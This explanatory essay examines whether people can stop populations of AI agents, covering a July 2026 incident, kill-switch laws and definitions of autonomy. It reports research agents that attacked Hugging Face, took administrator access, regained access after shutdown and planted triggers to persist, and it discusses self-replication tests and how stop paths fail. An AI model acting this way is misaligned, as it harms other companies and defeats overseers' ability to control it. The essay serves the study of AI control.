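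Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. That agent was still running, although without access it could no longer take part in the attack.

If the investigators are right about the outside process, someone or something at OpenAI terminated hundreds of agents, apparently without knowing that they were attacking another company. That would show that OpenAI could stop many agents at once, but not that anyone had used this ability to protect Hugging Face.

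### Thousands of separate launches

Researchers launched these agents separately, so unlike Maria's tree, a graph of who started whom would have OpenAI's researchers at the top and one very wide generation below. OpenAI's models can start subagents in some settings, using a tool built for the purpose, but OpenAI says the agents in this incident were working on independent tasks and found each other through channels it had not provided.

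The agents organised themselves once they were running. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, which handed over its notes because the coordinator had a much larger budget left.

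The agents that the coordinating agent recruited were already running with tasks of their own, so they were not its descendants. A command to stop the coordinating agent and all its descendants might have stopped only that agent and left the recruited ones running. Another agent could then have taken over its notes, as it had taken over another agent's.

Recruitment was also fast. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours. A limit on spawning would not have slowed this, because no new agents had to start. Responders needed a way to stop agents by the experiment they belonged to or the model they ran on, regardless of who had given them their latest instructions. OpenAI says it is developing such a tool, which will find and halt test runs by type of workload, agent or task.

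### The incident and the five conditions

Every agent ran on systems that OpenAI operated, so a complete list should have been possible, but the list was still incomplete ten days after the alert. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version that had been handling a little traffic.

OpenAI's staff could end the runs without approval from anyone outside the company. It was less clear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat includes clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

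**Independence.** Responders did not need the agents' cooperation to stop them, and the report describes no agent that prevented its own shutdown. But on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of the research infrastructure. If the stop had been controlled from that part, the agents might have been able to interfere with it.

Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that delay, the agents obtained more credentials and created an administrator account. Eight days earlier, other agents had gone from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so even a one-day deadline for stopping every agent would have been too long.

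**Finality** was the clearest failure. The measures of 5 July did not last, because agents in the next round of tests soon built another message board. On 19 July, agents in a different test run, using a different model, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. During the response on 20 July, staff ended six sets of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models. Some agents had also set up automatic triggers to send information to the board after the agents had finished.

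OpenAI probably could have stopped every agent in the July runs if someone had ordered it in time. If so, it had something close to termination reachability during an attack that lasted more than two days. A company can be able to stop all its agents and still let them do serious harm, because nobody with the power to stop them knows what the agents are doing.

Under OpenAI's new procedures, a second AI system reads the reasoning of models at work, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

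On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a run that raises a serious alert stops unless somebody shows that the alert is false. The two half-hours and the 35 seconds that Control Room needs add up to a little over an hour, while the attack on Hugging Face spread for 13 hours. The half-hours are OpenAI's targets, and the count starts only after the monitoring system has noticed a problem. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it tuned the system with hindsight.

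### The person who leaves

Suppose Maria resigns. On her last day, the IT department closes her accounts, which stops A and B. D, which the company couldn't see, keeps running. Closing the accounts also deletes the mailbox that held the password to D's rental account, so the company has locked itself out of D.

Before anyone closes Maria's accounts, she and a colleague should list the agents she has started, move each account to an office that will remain after she leaves, and confirm that the colleague can stop each agent. The colleague should test this by stopping something harmless, because a password that worked last spring may have expired. Agents that nobody wants to take over should end before Maria leaves.

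The same problem arises if Maria is on a flight, in hospital or asleep. If one person is reachable 90 percent of the time, an agent that runs all year has nobody to stop it for about 36 days in total. A second person who is independently reachable just as often reduces that to fewer than four days.

### The operator who refuses

Some people can stop an agent but don't want to. Maria might think reports of harm are exaggerated, or D might be earning her money. This is one reason Shavit and colleagues want deployers and data-centre operators to be able to stop an agent too. They suggest these parties could bear some responsibility for serious, continuing harm they could have stopped. They leave open how an outsider should tell a user that an agent is causing harm, and when the outsider has a right or a duty to stop the agent.

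Who pays for mistakes will strongly affect what a hosting company does. Let p be the probability that an agent is harmful, H the cost of leaving a harmful agent running, and L the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping the agent has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (H + L).

If H is $1 million and L is $50,000, the company should stop the agent once the probability of harm exceeds about 5 percent. But if the company has to compensate a customer for the full $50,000 after a mistaken stop and would pay only $10,000 of the damage from a harmful agent, its threshold rises to 50,000 / 60,000, or about 83 percent. It would then rationally leave many dangerous agents running. If it paid for the harm but never for mistaken stops, it would stop customers' agents at the slightest suspicion.

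Shavit and colleagues also want society to settle in advance how far developers, deployers and users remain liable for an agent after they have lost control of it. Otherwise, these parties could use the loss of control as an excuse. Shavit and colleagues expect them to invest more in keeping control if they remain liable. That incentive is weaker for a person or small company that could never pay for the damage.

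### The risk of too many stops

Giving more people the power to stop an agent means more people can misuse that power. A competitor could file false complaints with a hosting company, an attacker could steal an administrator's login, or a government could press data centres to switch off lawful agents it dislikes. Shavit and colleagues ask what limits would keep shutdowns from being used to police harmless uses. They also point out that stopping even a faulty agent may be wrong if it is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

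Honest mistakes are probably a more common problem. Suppose three people can stop an agent. Each is reachable in 90 percent of emergencies and has a 2 percent chance of wrongly stopping the agent after a false alarm. If they act independently, the rule for combining their decisions makes a large difference.

| Who can order the stop | Chance that nobody can stop a harmful agent | Chance of a mistaken stop after a false alarm |
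|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three people | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three people together | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two people nearly eliminates mistaken stops, but it would fail a strict test of termination reachability because no single human could stop the agent. Real people are also less independent than we assumed in the table. All three may see the same faulty dashboard or lose access in the same network outage.

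One compromise is to let any of the three stop the agent immediately, but require two of them to restart it or delete its saved state. A mistaken stop then loses some time but no data, and no one can undo a justified stop alone. This suits A, which can resume from its log, but is much less suitable for an agent handling a medical emergency. Such an agent needs a safe way to hand its work to a person or a simpler program before it stops.

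Defenders of extra stop-holders can also reply that much of the power already exists. The company that hosts D can switch off the server today, for good reasons or bad ones. A rule would require the company to answer complaints, keep a record and explain each stop, which would make abuse easier to detect. The reply is weaker if the rule also requires hosts to find out what their customers' agents are doing, because that requirement would create a new opportunity for surveillance.

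### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The two articles cover most of what the person at the end of a stop path needs.

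These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 concerns "the system" and doesn't mention agents that the system starts. If A sorted job applications, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, its provider would have to supply a way to halt it. The same duty would probably cover B if it came with A as part of one product. C belongs to another company, and D didn't exist when A was designed, so a stop button for A could satisfy a narrow reading of the article even if C and D kept running. Many ordinary coding agents are not high-risk systems, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

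### American bills and guidance

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. This description is based on a draft dated 13 July, posted by the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu.

The draft applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise these definitions and order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as interference with a lawful shutdown, at least ten deaths, or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct. A company that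 disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The draft also addresses some of the worries about abuse. The secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving work to a backup. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last for days.

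The draft does not mention agents that a system has started. In Maria's case, an order to stop the hosted model would halt A and B, and also C if it ran on the same model, but not D. The draft might not cover the organisation that published D's model either, since the organisation may only have offered the files for download.

A repeat of the July 2026 attack might also fall outside the draft bill, even though that attack drew attention to the bill. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents in the attack were taking a test. The exception arguably ended when they reached another company's systems, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "structured testing". The draft also covers systems that a company makes available to others, while the research model behind most of the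 attack was for internal use only.

A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that such a broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analysing prescriptions. He proposed that a committee study the question first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The objection blocked the fast track but did not defeat the bill.

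The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem of descendants. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would ask NIST, the US standards agency, to develop ways to discover and control agents, including guidelines on how organisations should track agents and verify who built them. Tracking would help someone find D, which a kill switch in a hosted model can't do. By mid-September, the bill's sponsors had announced it but not formally introduced it.

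None of these proposals was law at that point. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes another draft under negotiation, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It also reports that President Trump considered existing powers adequate, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

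The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 come closer to covering descendants than either kill-switch bill, because they also deal with what a stopped agent leaves behind. They apply to training and testing, which the House draft largely excludes. But no company has to follow them, and they can't give Maria any power over C.

### When others still rely on the agent

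A principal may still be liable for an agent's actions after ending the agent's authority. In the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, the principal is the person the agent acts for. If a principal leads a supplier to believe that an agent may place orders, the agent has "apparent authority", and the principal may have to honour the orders even if the agent no longer has permission. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, explains that apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

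Suppose A has ordered parts from the same supplier every week for a year, and Maria's company has always paid. On Monday, Maria revokes A's authority and ends its process, but an order that A scheduled earlier goes out on Tuesday. The supplier can't know that anything has changed, so it ships the parts, and the company may well have to pay for them. If D had a copy of A's login to the supplier's website and kept ordering, the company could face the same claim for payment each week.

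Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI agents. The law has usually treated software as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Treating A as a tool might not help the company, because the order would then look like the company's own. The supplier would have a weaker case if the order was obviously strange, such as one for a hundred times the usual quantity.

Maria should therefore tell the people who deal with her agents as soon as she revokes the agents' authority, and ask them to confirm that they received the message. This is easy for a supplier she knows but harder for companies that only C or D has dealt with, because she may first learn of them when they send a bill.

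## Does losing the stop make a population of agents autonomous?

Suppose that nobody ever finds D's server. D works through its tasks, pays its bills and starts more agents. Many people would call D and its descendants autonomous because nobody can stop them. To turn this reason into a criterion, define the autonomous part of a population as every live instance that no accountable human can stop. If S(h, x) again means that human h has an adequate stop path to instance x, that part is

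U = {x : no accountable human h has S(h, x)}.

Here U contains D and its descendants but not A, B or C. A tree has termination reachability exactly when U is empty.

### The argument for the criterion

Ordinary spawning and alarming replication can look the same in a log. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four steps: getting access to a second machine, copying the agent's code and weights to it, installing the model, and starting the agent. An engineer who sets up a second copy of an agent to serve more customers takes the same steps.

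Pan and colleagues also required the copy to keep running if the original ended. They therefore tested mainly open-weight models, because a provider can cut off every copy that calls a hosted model. But a copy that doesn't need the original may still be easy for people to stop. The copies in these tests, for example, ran in containers on the researchers' own hardware.

If the engineer's copy and an escaped one can have the same steps, model and behaviour, something else has to distinguish them. Defenders of the criterion say it is whether people can still stop the agents. If they can, the harm from a mistake is limited to what the agents do before someone stops them. The criterion is also practical, because people can test it with a shutdown drill without having to know what the model is trying to achieve.

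The closest published support is *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), which argues that an agent's autonomy is "nominal rather than real" if its host can override it or manipulate its outputs. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. But it is concerned with tampering. Its system lets outsiders check that an output came from the agent and does not prevent the host from suppressing outputs, so an agent could pass every check while its host could still switch it off.

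The argument has a gap, because an escaped copy usually differs from the engineer's in other ways: nobody approved it, and perhaps nobody knows about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses these differences to define a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It treats a deployment's robustness against removal as a separate matter. Defenders of the argument can reply that knowledge and permission make little difference by themselves. If Maria learned about D tomorrow, or even approved of it, D could still do everything it could do before. This shows that the stop matters more for safety, but not that "autonomous" means lacking one.

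### Three rival definitions

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced METR's idea of autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system has this capability to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The agents they tested in 2023 were far from having this capability.

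Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control, because they wanted the threshold to remain useful if someone had already leaked the weights. A system could therefore meet the threshold while sealed in a laboratory where staff could switch it off at any time. The great advantage of this definition is that a capability test can show that an agent might get away before one does, whereas U stays empty until then. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, comes closer to the stop criterion because it includes the ability to persist on a machine for a long time.

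In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, on other machines or clusters "without human supervision". They tested this in Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines. They instructed an agent to keep its service available while an automated process kept removing copies of it. To finish the task, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process would leave alone. Seven of the 21 model configurations did so at least once, while several others only added copies to the shrinking deployment.

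Even the successful agents stayed in the same cluster, so its administrator could presumably have deleted every copy. The definition therefore includes replication that people can easily end. It also excludes D, because B installed a different model rather than a copy of itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. It describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 5, the user can read the agent's logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch, so the user can still stop an agent that is fully autonomous in this sense.

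The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. But the user can be another agent, as in Maria's tree, where A is B's user and B is D's. If D had to ask B before every action, D would have little autonomy under this definition, even if no human knew that either agent existed. The levels describe how one agent relates to its user, so they don't show whether people control a whole tree.

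### Five cases on which the definitions disagree

| Case | No accountable human can stop them | Able to replicate and adapt | Copied itself without supervision | Level of autonomy from its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervised coding agent with hundreds of subagents | No | Depends on the model | No | Low or middling for the main agent, perhaps high for the subagents |
| An agent that copies its weights inside a company cluster that staff can switch off | No | Not shown by copying alone | Yes, if nobody supervised it | Depends on whether it had to ask |
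| A weak self-hosted agent that nobody can locate | Yes | No | Only if it made its own copy | Depends on its design |
| Agents whose criminal operator could stop them but refuses | Depends on whether the operator counts | Depends on the model | Not if the operator supervises the copying | Depends on how closely the operator directs them |
| Agents that someone could stop but nobody is watching | No | Depends on the model | Yes, if they copy themselves | High |

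The coding agent may have more descendants than D ever will, but one person can end them all, so size is a poor test. The copying agent in the cluster is more worrying, especially if nobody told it to copy itself, because it might do the same somewhere with weaker controls. That is a reason to investigate it, but the staff still control its copies.

The weak agent is the hardest case for the stop criterion. For example, a small model on a forgotten home computer might post the same advertisement every morning. Nobody knows where the computer is, so the agent is in U, but it can't earn money, move or change its approach. Calling it autonomous overstates what it can do, although people have certainly lost control of it.

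The criminal's agents cause a different problem. If the criminal counts as an accountable human, U is empty, even though the victims and the police can't stop the agents. If the criminal doesn't count, the agents count as autonomous even though they do exactly as they are told, and the criminal gains an excuse for what they do. It is more accurate to say that only the criminal can stop them.

The unwatched agents fit what researchers call passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes this as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight, rather than an AI system actively undermining control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions among the causes. OpenAI's agents were in roughly this position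 during the July 2026 attack. Whether nobody can stop the agents or nobody does makes no difference to a victim, but it matters to the company that runs them, because the first problem requires new ways to stop the agents and the second requires better monitoring.

### The objection from computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Robert Morris released one in 1988 that spread to thousands of computers, and he had no way to recall it. The worm followed a short, fixed set of instructions. If no one can stop even a program that simple, then losing the ability to stop a population of agents may show only that people have lost control of them, not that the agents are autonomous.

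*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this objection. It argues that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

Defenders of the criterion can limit it to AI agents, which plan and adapt, unlike the Morris worm. This excludes the worm but adds a second requirement, so losing the stop is no longer enough for autonomy. Alternatively, they can accept that the worms formed an autonomous population, much as a colony of bacteria can sustain itself without intelligence. That position is consistent, but it gives up most of what people mean when they call an AI agent autonomous. Either way, the objection succeeds against the claim that losing the stop is sufficient for autonomy.

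### Which people count, how long they have and what they can spend

A court or a government could have almost any server seized, so U is nearly always empty if their power counts. If only Maria's power counts, U includes even C, which an engineer at the other company could stop in minutes.

The best reply is to state whose ability to stop agents counts (H), how long they have (t) and the most they can spend (c). Let U(H, t, c) be the set of agents they can't stop within those limits. Adding people to H or raising either limit can remove agents from U but never add any, because every stop path that qualified before still qualifies. If H contains only Maria and t is one minute, D is in U. If H also includes the hosting company and t is a day, D is no longer in U once someone identifies its server.

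This makes autonomy relative to other people's powers. Other useful ratings are relative in a similar way. Laboratories, for example, rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a burglar with particular tools. But a company could choose generous limits and then announce that it has no autonomous agents, so anyone who reports a result should also report the limits.

Some designs are meant to put agents beyond any authority. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes agents that exist on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain. Such an agent keeps its keys in sealed hardware that even its deployer can't open. If it runs out of money, anyone can revive it with a small payment. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites an experiment called Spore.fun as evidence that such agents already operate with no human able to stop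 them.

That claim is probably too strong. The agent's model has to run on somebody's chips, and although sealed hardware can keep the owner from reading or changing the agent, the owner can still cut the power. The main difficulty is coordination, since many owners in several countries might have to act before anyone restarted the agent. The design makes a stop slower and more expensive, and may make it impossible for any one government.

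### What a yes-or-no test hides

A tree of 10,000 agents fails the test whether one agent is unreachable or all of them are. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, notes that early work treated loss of control mainly as crossing a threshold. It argues that control can be lost to different degrees.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to independence into four levels:

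1. A person supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host or account, so shutting down that instance can disable it.
3. It can set up new instances faster than others can take them down, so its lineage survives even though individual instances do not.
4. It can also change its strategies, tools and code when conditions change.

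The third level reveals a problem that a check of each agent separately would miss. Suppose that each agent starts another every 10 days on average, and that someone finds and stops each agent after 20 days on average. The rates are λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.05 per agent per day, so the expected population grows as

N(t) = N₀ · e^((λ − μ)t) = N₀ · e^(0.05t),

and doubles about every 14 days. This differs from the operator who could stop only a fixed number of agents a second, because here the number of stops rises with the number of agents. The lineage can still grow forever, even though somebody eventually stops every agent in it.

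A small population can die out by chance. If births and stops happen at random at these rates, the lineage dies out with probability (μ/λ)^N₀, which is 50 percent when it starts with one agent and about 0.1 percent when it starts with ten. Responders therefore gain a lot by acting while there are only one or two agents. A time limit on stopping the whole tree would catch this problem, but a separate limit for each agent would not.

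METR's findings are also hard to express as a yes or no. It judged that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't have made one robust to a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. Such a deployment might still survive routine maintenance, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw from the assessment without public notice.

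A yes-or-no test is still useful as an alarm. If an unreachable agent can start others, there may soon be many, so even one is a reason to act. But the test can't show how bad the situation is or whether it is getting worse.

### Stops that are too expensive to use

Suppose a hospital depends on an agent that schedules its surgeries. An administrator can end the agent in seconds, but surgeons would then have to cancel a week of work. The administrator has a stop path but may never be willing to use it.

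*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) allows for such costs. It classifies events by how severe the harm is and how difficult the event is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers limited harm that is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers great harm that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The paper also found that definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that loss of control is irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

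People can lose control of an agent because they depend on it, even if the agent is no more independent than before. Defenders of the stop criterion could use the cost limit c to put the hospital's agent in U, but that agent may follow every instruction and never act on its own initiative. It would count as autonomous only because the hospital had no backup, and would no longer count as autonomous once the hospital bought one. Reporting the cost of a stop separately is clearer, and the hospital can reduce that cost by practising working without the agent.

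### A profile for Maria's tree

A profile can record the degrees with four measures: the share of instances that someone can stop, the time this takes, the number of people or organisations that can do it independently, and the share whose status nobody knows. Suppose Maria's tree has grown to 40 recorded instances (an invented figure).

| Group | Instances | Who can stop them | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
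| A, B and their subagents in Maria's harness | 20 | Maria, or the model provider | 5 seconds |
| C and its helpers | 6 | One engineer at the other company | 20 minutes |
| D and other agents on its server | 4 | The hosting company | 3 hours |
| D's descendants on servers that nobody has found | 6 | Nobody | No limit |
| Agents that C's records list but nobody can check | 4 | Unknown | Unknown |

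The tree fails the yes-or-no test because of D's six hidden descendants, which still send messages. The profile gives more detail:

- **Reach:** People can stop 30 of the 40 instances, or 75 percent. Nobody can stop another 15 percent.
- **Time:** If everyone starts at once, half the instances are gone in 5 seconds, 65 percent in 20 minutes and 75 percent in 3 hours.
- **Independent stop-holders:** Half the instances have two and a quarter have only one. If the engineer at the other company were unavailable, reach would fall from 75 to 60 percent.
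- **Unknown:** Nobody can say whether 10 percent of the instances are running, or who could stop them. If someone turns out to be able to stop all four, reach rises to 85 percent.

Maria should address each weakness differently, by looking for the missing servers, asking C's operator to check its records and getting a second engineer authorised to stop C. A single score would hide these differences, because a tree with excellent reach but very slow stops could score the same as one with fast stops and poor reach.

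The percentages can mislead without the counts. If A started 160 more harmless subagents in Maria's harness, reach would rise from 75 to 95 percent, although D's hidden descendants would be no easier to stop. If Maria and the others instead stopped all 30 agents they could reach, reach would fall to zero among the agents known to remain, even though the situation would have improved.

The profile also doesn't measure what the agents can do. Six unreachable agents that post advertisements matter less than one that can break into a bank. A single profile doesn't show whether the unreachable group is growing, so Maria would need to repeat it.

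### Necessary, sufficient or one dimension among several

A population of agents isn't necessarily autonomous just because humans can no longer stop it. Humans can no longer stop the worm or the small model on the home computer, but neither one can manage its own affairs.

Losing the stop probably isn't necessary for autonomy either. A level-5 agent could run a business for a year, making every decision itself, while its owner had an off-switch and never used it. Most people would call that agent autonomous. Similarly, people are autonomous even though the police could arrest them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for autonomous agents that nobody can shut down, which implies that other autonomous agents can be stopped.

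Losing the stop is necessary for autonomy in a stronger sense, meaning freedom from anyone's power. Some political philosophers argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. By the same reasoning, an agent is not independent while someone can end it at will, even if nobody ever does. But that is a demanding standard, and developers usually mean something else when they call an agent autonomous. Even Qu and colleagues' self-sovereign agents only have to be difficult for any single actor to shut down, not impossible. They also have to work without real-time oversight, pay for themselves and adapt.

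Whether people can still stop every agent is therefore best understood as one dimension of autonomy, alongside what an agent can do, how much it involves its user and whether it can support itself. It is a much better test of whether people have lost control than of whether the agents are autonomous. "Unreachable" is a more accurate word than "autonomous" for agents that people can't stop, because it describes a limit on what people can do and implies nothing about the agents' abilities.

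D shows why the dimensions need to be kept apart. If nobody can find its server, D is unreachable from the day B starts it. But while D earns less than its server costs, it will eventually run out of money and stop on its own. Once it can cover that cost, it becomes much harder to get rid of, even though nobody can stop it in either case.
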